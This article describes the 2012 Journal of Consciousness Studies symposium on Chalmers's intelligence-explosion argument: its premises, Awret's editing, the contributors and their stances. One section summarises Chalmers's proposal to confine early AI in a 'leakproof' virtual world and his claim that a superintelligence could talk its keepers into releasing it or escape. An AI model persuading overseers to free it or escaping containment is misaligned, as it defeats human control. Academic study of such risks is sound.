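# The 2012 singularity symposium in the Journal of Consciousness Studies: its editing, contributors and arguments

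## The article the commentators were answering

The singularity symposium of 2012 is a set of 26 commentaries, by 28 authors, on David Chalmers's article about machines more intelligent than people, *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* (JCS) published them in two double issues, 19(1–2) and 19(7–8), with the physicist and philosopher Uziel Awret as guest editor. Chalmers, a philosopher known mainly for his work on consciousness, also wrote the reply that closed the exchange. He uses "singularity", or "intelligence explosion", to mean a rapid rise to superintelligence as each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one. He argued that superintelligent machines will exist within centuries unless something stops people from building them. He then asked how to make the outcome good, and whether human beings could join such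 a world by moving their minds onto computers.

JCS began in 1994 as a refereed journal for everyone with a professional interest in consciousness, from philosophers and neuroscientists to anaesthetists and physicists. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield, later one of the 28 commentators, described its early practices in *The mind's pot-pourri* (1995), a review for Times Higher Education. A general reader vetted each submission before an expert saw it, which kept the prose accessible, and authors answered one another from issue to issue. A target-article symposium organises such exchanges around one paper, the target article, which every contributor discusses before its author replies. The journal's *Consciousness, Life, & the Enactive Approach* (2011), for instance, has one "Target Paper" on its contents page and a column of "Commentaries" below it. Chalmers's earlier JCS paper on the "hard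 problem", the question of how physical processes could give rise to subjective experience, had drawn 26 commentaries, which he answered together in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*.

### From Good's idea to print

The central idea of Chalmers's 2010 article dates from 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded, in a passage that Chalmers quotes near the start, that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make". The word "singularity" came from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge in 1983.

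Chalmers separates two of the several meanings people have given "singularity". Good described an intelligence explosion. In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described a speed explosion. He reasoned that if computers double in speed with every two years of design work, and the computers themselves do the designing, the doublings take two years, one year, six months, and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years. Chalmers grants that physical limits would end the series early. Either explosion could happen without the other. In the article, "singularity" always means an intelligence explosion, whether or not a speed explosion accompanies it.

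In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers traced his interest to the early 1990s, when he was a graduate student in Douglas Hofstadter's AI laboratory at Indiana University. He had the impression then that he had thought of the intelligence explosion himself, though he adds that he had probably picked it up from others. An invitation to the Singularity Summit in New York on 3–4 October 2009 got him to work on the subject. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an independent organisation outside the universities, ran the summit, and KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) listed him and Kurzweil as the headliners. According to Discover, Chalmers admitted to the audience that he was an outsider.

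Much of the article was already in that talk. *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation* (Wood, 2009), an audience member's summary, lists the same three grades of machine intelligence and four ways of improving it. Chalmers called direct programming "really hard", brain emulation "not extendible" and learning "still hard", and said simulated evolution was "where my money is". The article is more cautious. In it, he doubts that direct programming will succeed but does not rule out any of the other three.

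Over the following months he presented the material at West Point, in Delhi, at several universities and at the 2010 Tucson consciousness conference, where he and Awret agreed that it would suit a symposium. The Oxford Martin School's *Lecture* (2010) announced the talk for 10 May under the title the article later took. The article appeared in JCS 17(9–10), pages 7–65. The contents list from the publisher, Imprint Academic, shows it simply as the first paper in a mixed issue that also has articles on William James and on inner speech, and a consciousness limerick.

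Chalmers complained that few academics had taken up Good's paper, although Good was an eminent academic himself, and that the discussion had moved to internet forums, popular books and the Singularity Institute's workshops. He guessed that the speculative flavour of the idea had put academics off, and called their resistance "a shame". He listed exceptions, including Hofstadter, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson. His remedy was to set out the case as premises and a conclusion, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion could see what they had to deny and the consequences of denying it.

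### The argument, premise by premise

Three labels carry the argument. AI is artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. With these, Chalmers argues as follows:

1. Before long, absent defeaters, there will be AI.
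2. If there is AI, then soon after, absent defeaters, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, then soon after, absent defeaters, there will be AI++.
4. So, before too long, absent defeaters, there will be AI++.

Chalmers calls the premises, in order, the equivalence, extension and amplification premises. "Before long" means within centuries, "soon after" means within decades, and "before too long" is the sum of one "before long" and two "soon afters". He deliberately chose generous spans. Good had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers distrusted forecasts based on hardware trends because he thought the main bottleneck was software. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he gave it a better than even chance before 2100.

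A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Motivational defeaters are matters of will, such as people banning the research or an AI+ deciding that creating a successor is not in its interest. Because a defeater only blocks the use of a capacity, a discovery that humans lack the capacity to build anything smarter than themselves would not count as one, and would refute a premise. If anything that prevented a singularity counted as a defeater, the conclusion would be close to trivial. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind. When he raised the subject at West Point, however, the cadets and staff agreed that the US government would not block AI+, since that would only make a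 foreign power more likely to develop it first.

**Equivalence.** Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One relies on brain emulation, a simulation of the brain's internal processes close enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. He says the brain is a machine in the same sense as every other organ, a complex system of law-governed parts. He argues that humans will be able to emulate this machine before long, because computers can in principle simulate microphysical processes as closely as one likes, and neuroscience and technology keep advancing. An emulated brain would be AI, since Chalmers stipulates that intelligence, for this argument, is purely a matter of behaviour. He puts off the question of whether the emulation would be conscious, arguing that machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world either way.

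The other argument starts from evolution, which produced human-level intelligence without foresight. People can plan, so they should be able to produce it much faster. The argument depends on evolution having worked mechanically, without a miracle or extraordinary luck, and Chalmers adds that assumption to a revised version of the premise.

**Extension.** Getting from AI to AI+ depends on how the AI was created. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it so that it yields more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, since, as he remarks, better sex does not produce genius babies. Brain emulation is not extendible either, because past a certain point a better emulation is only a more faithful copy. Programs, learning algorithms and artificial evolution are extendible, since their makers can nearly always improve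 them. Even if emulation came first, he expects it to lead soon to an extendible method, for example through emulated researchers running on fast hardware or in large clusters.

**Amplification.** The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's reasoning made explicit, and it turns on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: a gain in a system's intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Write I(x) for the intelligence of a system x, and D(x) for the intelligence of the best system that x can design. Then, for any two systems a and b of the relevant kind,

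if I(b) = I(a) + δ, then D(b) ≥ D(a) + δ.

If the designer's intelligence increases by δ, the intelligence of what it designs increases by at least δ. Depending on the scale used to measure intelligence, gains of a fixed size might never add up to a real superintelligence, so Chalmers also allows δ to be a ratio. The thesis then becomes that if I(b) = δ × I(a), then D(b) ≥ δ × D(a), with δ greater than 1.

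Let AI₀ be the human designers and AI₁ the first AI+, which is δ times as intelligent as they are. Since AI₀ could design something δ times as intelligent as itself, the thesis implies that AI₁ can do the same by designing AI₂. The same applies to AI₂ and every later system. If there are no defeaters, each system uses this capacity, and after n generations intelligence is δⁿ times the human level.

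Suppose human intelligence is 100 on some scale and each generation is 10% more intelligent than its designer, so that δ is 1.1. The series runs 110, 121, 133.1 and so on. If superintelligence means 100 times the human level, a figure Chalmers uses for illustration, the 49th generation passes it. If the gains instead halve each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the series runs 110, 115.5, 118.4 and levels off near 121.

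The thesis only has to hold for one class of systems and for the number of generations needed. Humans must also be able to build the first member of that class. The "soon after" in the premise rests on the separate claim that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than a brain and so will finish each round of design sooner.

This argument assumes that intelligence is one measurable thing, which many researchers doubt, so Chalmers restates it without that assumption. He starts with a self-amplifying capacity G, meaning that systems with more of it can create systems with proportionately more of it again. Programming ability might be one. He then supposes that a large enough rise in G always brings some rise in H, a capacity people care about, such as skill at scientific reasoning. If G explodes, H then explodes too. He summarizes the argument as "self-amplification plus correlation plus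 manifestation = singularity", and each term has a corresponding obstacle. A structural obstacle is that there may be no self-amplifying capacity, perhaps because returns diminish. A correlation obstacle is that the capacity that explodes may have little to do with anything of interest. A manifestation obstacle is that there may be defeaters.

### Making it go well, and living through it

The second part of the article is about how to get a good outcome. Chalmers divides the constraints on AI into internal and external ones. Internal constraints concern the machine's own make-up, above all its values. He would prefer AI based on human brains, since emulated or enhanced people would probably keep roughly human values. Failing that, he thinks designers should make machines value things such as human survival and scientific progress. They might also make the earliest systems averse to creating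 successors, so that people had time to study each generation before the next. How well this could work depends partly on whether reason determines values. Chalmers leans towards David Hume's view that it doesn't, which would mean that a machine of any intelligence could have any values. But if Immanuel Kant was right that a fully rational being is a moral one, an intelligence explosion might bring a "morality explosion" with it, though the machines might also reject the values their makers had chosen.

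External constraints concern the machine's surroundings. Chalmers proposes creating early AI inside a virtual world and observing it there before giving it any access to this one. Ideally this would be a "leakproof singularity", in which nothing gets out and no information about humans gets in, because a superintelligence that understood human psychology could talk its keepers into releasing it. He concedes that this ideal is unattainable, since observing the virtual world lets information out, and an AI++ that wanted to escape almost certainly would. He still thinks the method is safer for the first AI and AI+ systems than building them with physical bodies.

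In the third part, Chalmers considers what place humans could have in a world with AI++. He sees four possibilities (extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration) and prefers the last, in which people become superintelligent themselves. In the long run that probably means uploading, the transfer of a brain's processes to a computer. A laboratory might slice and scan a frozen brain, which destroys it, or tiny devices might replace the neurons of a living brain one at a time. Another kind of scan might leave the original brain unharmed.

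Chalmers holds a further-fact view of consciousness, on which complete knowledge of a system's physical structure leaves open whether and how the system has experiences. He also thinks that in the actual world the right causal organisation is enough for consciousness, whether neurons or silicon provide it, so an upload with that organisation would be conscious. He supports this second view with a thought experiment in which duplicates replace a person's neurons one by one while the person goes on behaving exactly as before. The person's consciousness must then vanish at a single replacement, fade while the person sincerely reports no change, or persist. Chalmers finds the first two possibilities very hard to believe.

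Chalmers is much less sure whether the upload would be the same person, and he gives arguments on both sides. Suppose a scan leaves Dave's body unharmed and produces a digital copy, DigiDave. The man still in the body seems to be Dave and DigiDave a copy, and it is hard to see why killing the man would turn the copy into Dave. But suppose instead that silicon replaces 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. No single month seems to end his life, so Dave apparently survives as a complete upload, and speeding the process up to hours or minutes seems to make no difference in principle. Chalmers also cites a 2009 survey that asked 931 professional philosophers about a closely related case, a teletransporter that rebuilds a person out of new matter. Of these, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31% the view that the person dies.

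Chalmers also discusses a further-fact view of personal identity, on which knowing all the physical and mental facts about Dave and DigiDave at each time would not settle whether Dave survives. He does not commit himself to it. On the deflationary view, there is no such deep fact, and being uploaded is not much worse than waking up in the morning. He judges gradual uploading the safest kind on either view. For people who die too early for it, he considers whether a superintelligence might rebuild them from brain scans, recordings and writings. He says his own plan is to write about the singularity, in the hope that someone will reconstruct him "if only to prove me wrong".

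## How Uziel Awret assembled and edited the two issues

Uziel Awret (1953–2026) came to consciousness research from physics. Born in Israel, he studied physics at the Technion, biophysics at Georgetown University and continental philosophy at George Mason University, and later taught physics at Trinity Washington University. According to *Uziel Awret*, a profile by Closer To Truth, an interview series to which he contributed, he worked on the physics of consciousness and developed a "Holographic Correspondence Theory". He guest-edited JCS several times. Besides the singularity issues, he worked on one with Anthony Freeman of the journal's staff and edited another, on "Superpsychism", in 2026. The Center for Consciousness Studies' *Affiliations A Z Index 2025* (2025), a list of conference participants, lists him at the Inspire Institute in Alexandria, Virginia.

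### From a party in Tucson to two issues

The Center, at the University of Arizona, runs a large conference in Tucson every two years. The programme for April 2010, *Toward a Science of Consciousness* (2010), lists a keynote by Chalmers on Thursday the 15th, with the same title as his later article. The conference ended on Saturday the 17th with its traditional "End-of-Consciousness" party. In *Introduction*, Awret (2012) recalls that he and Chalmers agreed on the symposium at one of these parties. They made the plan before the article was in print.

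JCS already had ties to the conference. Freeman sat on the programme committee, which Chalmers co-chaired, and the journal and its publisher had a stand there. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who later wrote one of the commentaries, spoke in a session on computational models of consciousness. The science fiction writer Robert Sawyer gave a keynote on the last day.

Awret wanted commentaries from philosophers, AI researchers, science fiction writers, futurists, cognitive scientists and biologists, among others. He thought this range fitted the journal's habit of exploring controversies in the sciences and humanities. JCS also put out an open call for submissions. The plan was then for a single issue in January 2012, but enough papers came in to fill two. Awret calls the papers "solicited" in one place and "invited and submitted" in another, and he doesn't say which authors he approached and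 which answered the call.

Some commentaries circulated long before JCS printed them. The economist Robin Hanson posted his online in July 2011. In *Hutter on Singularity* (2012), a blog post from just before 4 March, Hanson reports that a paper copy with thirteen responses had recently arrived in the mail. A note he added on the 4th links to the electronic edition. The publisher's record for Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) dates the paper 1 January, which must be the issue's nominal date. The printed copy arrived about 22 months after the party. The second issue followed later in 2012, with Chalmers's reply at the end.

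### Who was expected and who appeared

While the project was still a single issue, eight people had reportedly agreed to write for it: the philosophers Ned Block, Paul Churchland, Daniel Dennett and Jesse Prinz, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, and Kevin Kelly, Sawyer and Kurzweil. Only Dennett, Prinz, McDermott and Kurzweil appear in the printed symposium. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for his criticism of AI, was reportedly expected too but does not appear either.

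Awret doesn't mention the five absentees in his introduction, but their absence changed the collection. Block and Churchland had both written extensively on what makes something a mind, and by Chalmers's count in his reply, only three of the 26 commentaries focused mainly on consciousness. Without Sawyer, the only paper on science fiction is a survey by the writer Damien Broderick.

Awret's introduction has a later and much more reliable list. He names 25 people, with 14 commentaries for the first issue and ten for the second, and all 25 appeared. Selmer Bringsjord and Eric Steinhart each added a commentary after that, and Joseph Corabi joined Susan Schneider as a co-author, which brought the final totals to 26 commentaries by 28 people.

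### The contents of the two issues

The first issue opens with Awret's nine-page introduction. The 13 commentaries then run in alphabetical order of author from page 16 to page 214, as the contents list from Imprint Academic shows:

| Author | Title, shortened | Pages | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susan Blackmore | *She Won't Be Me* | 16–19 | 4 |
| Damien Broderick | *Terrible Angels* | 20–41 | 22 |
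| Barry Dainton | *On Singularities and Simulations* | 42–85 | 44 |
| Daniel Dennett | *The Mystery of David Chalmers* | 86–95 | 10 |
| Ben Goertzel | *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny…* | 96–111 | 16 |
| Susan Greenfield | *The Singularity* | 112–118 | 7 |
| Robin Hanson | *Meet the New Conflict, Same as the Old Conflict* | 119–125 | 7 |
| Francis Heylighen | *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* | 126–142 | 17 |
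| Marcus Hutter | *Can Intelligence Explode?* | 143–166 | 24 |
| Drew McDermott | *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers* | 167–172 | 6 |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber | *Philosophers & Futurists, Catch Up!* | 173–182 | 10 |
| Frank Tipler | *Inevitable Existence and Inevitable Goodness of the Singularity* | 183–193 | 11 |
| Roman Yampolskiy | *Leakproofing the Singularity* | 194–214 | 21 |

The papers vary so much in length that Awret can hardly have held everyone to the same limit. The median is 11 pages, but Dainton's is 44, which is more than a fifth of the 199 pages of commentary and as long as the six shortest papers combined.

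The second issue also has 13 commentaries, by Igor Aleksander, Bringsjord, Richard Brown, Corabi and Schneider, Kurzweil, Pamela McCorduck, Chris Nunn, Arkady Plotnitsky, Prinz, Murray Shanahan, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, Steinhart, and Burton Voorhees. The order again appears to be alphabetical. PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, lists McCorduck on pages 54–56 and Prinz on 77–86 in its record for McDermott's *Response to The Singularity by David Chalmers* (2012). Shanahan's *Satori Before Singularity* is on 87–102, and Steinhart's *The Singularity: Beyond Philosophy of Mind* (2012) is on 131–137. If the alphabetical order holds, Shulman and Bostrom have the 28 pages in between, and Voorhees has at most three pages before Chalmers's reply. The reply runs from 141 to 167, according to Chalmers's *papers on AI and computation*, an annotated list of his work. Chalmers had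 26 papers to answer in those 27 pages, which are a little under half the length of the article he was defending.

### How Awret sorted the commentaries

Alphabetical order gives a reader no idea of how the papers bear on one another, so Awret used his introduction to connect them. He goes through Chalmers's article step by step, restating the premises, and at each step describes the commentaries that take it up, including those still to come in the second issue. The result looks roughly like this, with each paper under the issue in which it actually appeared:

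| Step in Chalmers's article | First issue | Second issue |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI through brain emulation | Greenfield, Heylighen | Plotnitsky |
| Human-level AI through evolution | – | Shulman and Bostrom, Plotnitsky |
| From AI to AI+ | Hanson, McDermott, Schmidhuber, Heylighen | Kurzweil |
| From AI+ to AI++ | Tipler | Aleksander |
| Constraints on the machines' values | Schmidhuber, Tipler, Goertzel | McCorduck, Shanahan |
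| Constraints from outside | Goertzel, Yampolskiy, Hanson, Heylighen, Hutter | Voorhees, Nunn |
| Uploading in general | Dainton | Prinz |
| Uploading and consciousness | Dennett | Brown, Kurzweil |
| Uploading and personal identity | Blackmore, Dainton | Schneider |

Awret refers to several authors more than once. He cites Heylighen, for example, on whether anyone could emulate a brain, on minds that extend into their surroundings, and on whether an AI confined to a virtual world could be very intelligent.

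Some of these placements fit better than others. Yampolskiy wrote about how to confine an AI, which is the subject of Chalmers's section on the "leakproof singularity". It is less obvious why Hutter and Nunn are in the same part of the introduction. Awret's summary of Hutter is mostly about how a singularity would look from inside and outside, and his summary of Nunn is about the difficulty of defining intelligence. Tipler appears under the step to AI++, but he argues for a singularity from physics and doesn't take up the proportionality thesis, on which Chalmers's step depends. Awret says that Dennett sets the singularity aside to discuss Chalmers's view of consciousness. Broderick has no place in the scheme. Apart from the list of authors, he appears only in a footnote to a sentence about early science fiction stories.

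The scheme also makes the symposium look more like a point-by-point debate than Chalmers found it. Awret has Greenfield rejecting two numbered premises of the emulation argument, that the brain is a machine and that people will be able to emulate it. He says Heylighen "seems to" reject the same two, and he sets Aleksander against the amplification premise. Chalmers, who answered all three, wrote that they expressed their scepticism "without really engaging these arguments". Both descriptions can be fair, because a claim that the brain is non-computational conflicts with the emulation argument even if the author never worked through the premises. But Awret made many of these connections himself, and a reader who starts from his introduction may expect more direct argument with Chalmers than the papers contain.

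### Mistakes in print

The largest of several slips in Awret's introduction is that he lists Shulman and Bostrom as contributors to the first issue and describes their paper there, although it came out in the second. Readers knew within weeks that the paper had been moved. In *Journal of Consciousness Studies issue on the Singularity*, posted on 2 March 2012 on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, lukeprog listed the pair among the contributors still to come. His list did not include Bringsjord, Steinhart or Corabi.

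Awret names Pamela McCorduck correctly in his list of authors but four pages later calls her "philosopher Barbara McCorduck", though Chalmers counts her as a writer. Heylighen's "brain in a vat" appears as "brain in a vet". Awret also says that AI++ would be to humans as humans are to ants, whereas Chalmers used a mouse in the comparison.

One of Awret's loose phrases affects the argument. He reports that McCorduck and McDermott think "structural defeaters" are more likely than motivational ones, but Chalmers doesn't count structural obstacles, such as diminishing returns, as defeaters. Chalmers's conclusion already allows for defeaters, so someone who predicts one, such as a ban, can accept the whole argument, while someone who predicts diminishing returns has to reject a premise. Awret's phrase makes a disagreement with Chalmers look like a point Chalmers had conceded.

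The other known error is in McDermott's paper. McDermott produced a corrected version, and lukeprog linked to it and recommended it over the version JCS had printed. He also linked to supplementary material that McDermott said he hadn't had space for in the journal. The lack of space is a little surprising, since McDermott's commentary was the second-shortest in the issue at six pages, while Dainton's ran to 44.

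### Doubts about peer review

The LessWrong post drew 86 comments. The highest-voted one, by the user gwern, attacked Tipler's paper and ended by asking, "This was a peer-reviewed journal, right?" Gwern admitted to not being a mathematical physicist but objected that Tipler insisted on a closed universe, one that eventually collapses, against what gwern took to be the consensus among cosmologists. Gwern also objected that Tipler drew a whole system of ethics from a passage by the physicist Richard Feynman.

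Part of the worry was about reputation. The Singularity Institute intended to publish in philosophy journals, and the user Pfft wondered whether that was wise if it meant appearing beside work like Tipler's. Gwern argued the opposite, that if a paper like Tipler's could pass peer review, people would presumably think even less of writers who hadn't tried to pass or couldn't. Another user looked through back issues of JCS and was "far from impressed", but found a ranking that put the journal above *Noûs* and *Ethics*, two leading philosophy journals.

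Only one commenter, JohnD, discussed how special issues are edited. He wrote that editors often solicit the papers and correct them very little, so they get a much lighter review than an unsolicited article would at a top philosophy journal. He said twice that he didn't know whether JCS had done this. The thread is good evidence that Tipler's paper embarrassed some readers who were otherwise pleased to see the subject in an academic journal, but not of what Awret or the journal did with the paper before printing it.

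The journal's own statements don't settle whether the symposium papers were refereed. A 2014 copy of the Journal of Consciousness Studies home page describes it as "a peer-reviewed journal which examines these issues in plain English". Greenfield's 1995 account of how JCS vetted submissions concerns ordinary articles from the journal's early years. Neither covers invited commentaries, and Awret doesn't mention referees in his introduction, even in the acknowledgments. He does thank Goertzel for "sound advice" and Plotnitsky for useful discussions, so at least two contributors had some part in his thinking as editor. Some papers came through an open call, so somebody had to choose among them, but it is unclear on what basis.

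JCS was more explicit about its rules for submissions when it organised a later symposium on a paper by Chalmers about the "meta-problem" of consciousness, the problem of explaining why people think and say that there is a hard problem. Its call for papers, with a deadline of 15 February 2019, asked authors to remove identifying information from their files and stated that all submissions would be subject to review. Commentaries had to engage directly with Chalmers's paper and could not exceed 4,000 words, including notes and references. At about 350 words to a JCS page, that is eleven or twelve pages, and six of the 13 commentaries in the first singularity issue are longer. Broderick's survey of science fiction probably wouldn't have met the requirement for direct engagement either. The later rules don't show how JCS handled submissions in 2012, but they would have produced a narrower and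 more even collection than Awret's.

### The 2016 book

Imprint Academic combined the two issues in a book, *The Singularity: Could artificial intelligence really out-think us (and would we want it to)?*, published on 1 November 2016. Awret edited it, and the journalist Bryan Appleyard wrote an introduction. The 426-page book begins with Chalmers's 2010 article, which JCS had published more than a year before the first commentaries on it. The commentaries come next, followed by Chalmers's reply. In its description of the book, the publisher names five of the commentators: Dennett, Bostrom, Kurzweil, Goertzel and Tipler.

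## Who contributed and where they stood

The five commentators whom the publisher names in its description of the book are among the best known of the 28. Near the start of his reply, Chalmers names everyone by field. He counts nine academic philosophers, eight AI researchers, one person from each of eight other fields, two writers, and one researcher at the Singularity Institute:

| Chalmers's label | Contributors |
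|---|---|
| Academic philosophers (9) | Daniel Dennett, Nick Bostrom, Barry Dainton, Jesse Prinz, Susan Schneider, Selmer Bringsjord, Richard Brown, Joseph Corabi, Eric Steinhart |
| AI researchers (8) | Jürgen Schmidhuber, Marcus Hutter, Igor Aleksander, Murray Shanahan, Roman Yampolskiy, Ben Goertzel, Ray Kurzweil, Drew McDermott |
| Other fields (8) | Susan Blackmore (psychology), Susan Greenfield (neuroscience), Robin Hanson (economics), Francis Heylighen (cybernetics), Chris Nunn (psychiatry), Arkady Plotnitsky (cultural studies), Frank Tipler (physics), Burton Voorhees (mathematics) |
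| Writers (2) | Damien Broderick, Pamela McCorduck |
| Singularity Institute (1) | Carl Shulman |

Dennett had argued with Chalmers about consciousness since the 1990s and had written one of the 26 commentaries on the "hard problem" paper. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Most of the other philosophers were known mainly within their discipline. Dainton, at Liverpool, had written about the continuity of consciousness, and Prinz, in New York, about emotion and morality. Schneider had edited *Science Fiction and Philosophy*, a collection that reprinted an essay by Kurzweil (Rationally Speaking, 2011).

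The AI researchers did very different kinds of work. Schmidhuber led a neural-network research group in Switzerland. Hutter, a former member, had devised AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally rational agent. *Can Intelligence Explode?* lists his affiliations as ETH Zürich and the Australian National University, where Chalmers also worked. Aleksander, an engineer at Imperial College London, had built neural-network hardware and written about machine consciousness. In July 2012 the website Conscious Robots (2012) announced *Aristotle's Laptop*, his book with Helen Morton, as the first volume in a series on that subject. Shanahan was also at Imperial, but Chalmers puts him and Aleksander on opposite sides of the question. Yampolskiy, at the University of Louisville, had a background in computer security.

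Heylighen worked in Brussels on how networks of people and machines organise themselves. Plotnitsky wrote about literary theory and quantum physics, Voorhees was a mathematician at Athabasca University in Canada, and Nunn was a British psychiatrist interested in consciousness. McCorduck had written *Machines Who Think*, a history of AI. Broderick, an Australian novelist and critic, had published *The Spike*, a popular book on the singularity, in 1997. He later co-edited *Intelligence Unbound*, which includes an excerpt from the target article under the title *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014).

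Several other contributors had also been in this debate for years. In September 1998 Hanson edited an online discussion between Vernor Vinge and a group of commentators about Vinge's idea of the singularity. The list of invitees in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* includes Bostrom, Broderick and Heylighen, as well as I. J. Good. Three of the 28, Hutter, McDermott and Shulman, had also seen the target article before it came out, and Chalmers (2010) thanks them in a footnote for their comments. McDermott was evidently not persuaded and wrote one of the most sceptical papers.

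### How firm the labels are

Chalmers had to give each person one label, and several could equally have had another. Awret had wanted futurists in the symposium, but Chalmers has no futurist category and lists Kurzweil under AI. A January 2013 copy of Wikipedia's article *Technological singularity* calls Kurzweil a futurist. The AI label is defensible because he was also an inventor who had worked on machine reading and speech recognition for decades. But his forecasts had made him famous in this debate, and his work was quite unlike Hutter's or McDermott's.

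Awret classifies the contributors differently in his introduction. He calls Heylighen and Voorhees AI researchers, and Plotnitsky a "philosopher and cultural theorist". Chalmers counts Bringsjord as a philosopher, but Bringsjord also ran an AI laboratory at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. Neither Chalmers nor Awret mentions that this makes him a borderline case.

John Walker, a programmer who reviewed the 2016 book in Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2017), found the essays and their authors "all over the map" and counted nine commentaries by philosophers. He may have been relying on Chalmers's list of nine philosophers, who wrote eight articles because Corabi and Schneider shared one. Bostrom also shared an article, but his co-author, Shulman, was not on the list.

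### For and against

Chalmers also sorts the articles by stance. He counts about four as "wholeheartedly" in favour, meaning they endorse the claim that a singularity is likely. Another "eleven or so" lean that way or at least discuss the possibility sympathetically. Three are mildly sceptical, playing the singularity down without quite saying that it will not happen, and about seven are thoroughly sceptical. These add up to 25. Chalmers doesn't place the remaining article, Brown's, which is about zombies (imagined beings that behave like people but have no experiences) and simulated worlds.

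He never combines this sorting with his list of fields, but the names he gives are enough to do so. In the table below, an article counts as a philosopher's if at least one of its authors is on his list of philosophers, so Shulman and Bostrom are in the middle column.

| Stance | AI researchers | Philosophers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholeheartedly for | 3: Hutter, Kurzweil, Schmidhuber | 0 | 1: Tipler |
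| Sympathetic | 3: Goertzel, Shanahan, Yampolskiy | 4: Corabi and Schneider, Dainton, Shulman and Bostrom, Steinhart | 4: Blackmore, Broderick, McCorduck, Voorhees |
| Mildly sceptical | 0 | 2: Dennett, Prinz | 1: Hanson |
| Wholly sceptical | 2: Aleksander, McDermott | 1: Bringsjord | 4: Greenfield, Heylighen, Nunn, Plotnitsky |
| Not placed | 0 | 1: Brown | 0 |
| Articles | 8 | 8 | 10 |

Six of the eight articles by AI researchers are favourable, compared with four of the eight by philosophers, and no philosopher is wholeheartedly in favour. The other ten articles are evenly split. AI researchers may have been more inclined than philosophers to believe in the singularity.

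The numbers are too small to show a real difference between the AI researchers and the philosophers. The two groups wrote 16 articles, ten of them favourable. If those ten were assigned at random, the AI researchers would have six or more about three times in ten. The contrast is sharper for wholehearted support, with three supporters among the AI researchers and none among the philosophers, but chance alone would give all three to the AI researchers one time in ten. Two of the three, Hutter and Schmidhuber, had also worked together, so their opinions hardly count as independent.

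Relabelling a few contributors also changes how opinion divides by field. If Heylighen and Voorhees move to the AI column, as Awret's descriptions suggest, and Bringsjord joins them, the AI researchers divide into three for, four sympathetic and four wholly sceptical. None of the remaining philosophers is wholly sceptical, and most of the symposium's wholehearted sceptics are then AI researchers.

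### What the stances measure

Some articles don't fit neatly into their rows. Hutter writes that he essentially agrees with all Chalmers's statements and analysis, but he defines a singularity more strictly, as an infinite change in some observable quantity within a finite time. He thinks the laws of physics will probably rule that out, though he expects that computers could still come close enough that the difference would matter little. He also allows that engineering difficulties might stop the process well before then, in which case the result would be more like the agricultural or industrial revolution, or "even less spectacular".

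Heylighen, at the other end of the table, doesn't rule out superhuman intelligence. In his abstract for *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), he rejects the idea that intelligence could arise in a system cut off from the world, and proposes that superhuman intelligence can emerge only from a network of people, computers and other technologies, which he calls the "Global Brain". He is therefore sceptical of Chalmers's route. McDermott, by Chalmers's account, allows that there could be hundreds of AI+ systems, machines more intelligent than any human. He doubts the further step to AI++. The same row of the table would also include someone who thought that machines would never match a human being.

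The sceptical rows can include people who accept Chalmers's argument, because he sorts the articles by whether they treat a singularity as likely. Someone who expects a defeater can think a singularity unlikely and still accept the argument. Prinz comes close to this position, since he expects some catastrophe to happen first, and Chalmers replies that he is happy enough with the limited conclusion. Hanson, according to Awret, agrees with all three premises, but Chalmers puts him among the mild sceptics because Hanson thinks the conclusion is too weak to matter. So at least two of the three mild sceptics are classed that way for reasons that don't undermine the argument.

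The sympathetic row has the opposite problem, because an author could be placed in it without defending anything. In *How hard is artificial intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examine one objection to the argument from evolution, one of Chalmers's two arguments for human-level AI. They find that the objection can be wholly or moderately answered, depending on unsettled questions about how to reason from one's own existence, and that other challenges to the argument remain. They defend one part of the case, with qualifications, and make no forecast. Blackmore discusses whether an upload would be the same person, which could interest someone who thinks uploading will never happen.

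Chalmers's count by main subject, which covers all 26 articles, shows how common this is. Twelve articles are mainly about whether there will be a singularity, or human-level AI at all. These are the seven by the wholehearted sceptics and those by McCorduck, Prinz, Schmidhuber, Shulman and Bostrom, and Tipler. Goertzel, Hanson and Yampolskiy write about how to handle a singularity, and Hutter, Shanahan and Voorhees about its character and consequences. Brown, Dennett and Kurzweil write about consciousness, and Blackmore, Dainton, and Corabi and Schneider about personal identity. Broderick connects the singularity with science fiction, and Steinhart with theology.

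Comparing subject with stance gives a clearer pattern than comparing field with stance:

| Stance | Mainly on whether it will happen | Mainly on something else |
|---|---|---|
| Wholeheartedly for | 2 | 2 |
| Sympathetic | 2 | 9 |
| Mildly sceptical | 1 | 2 |
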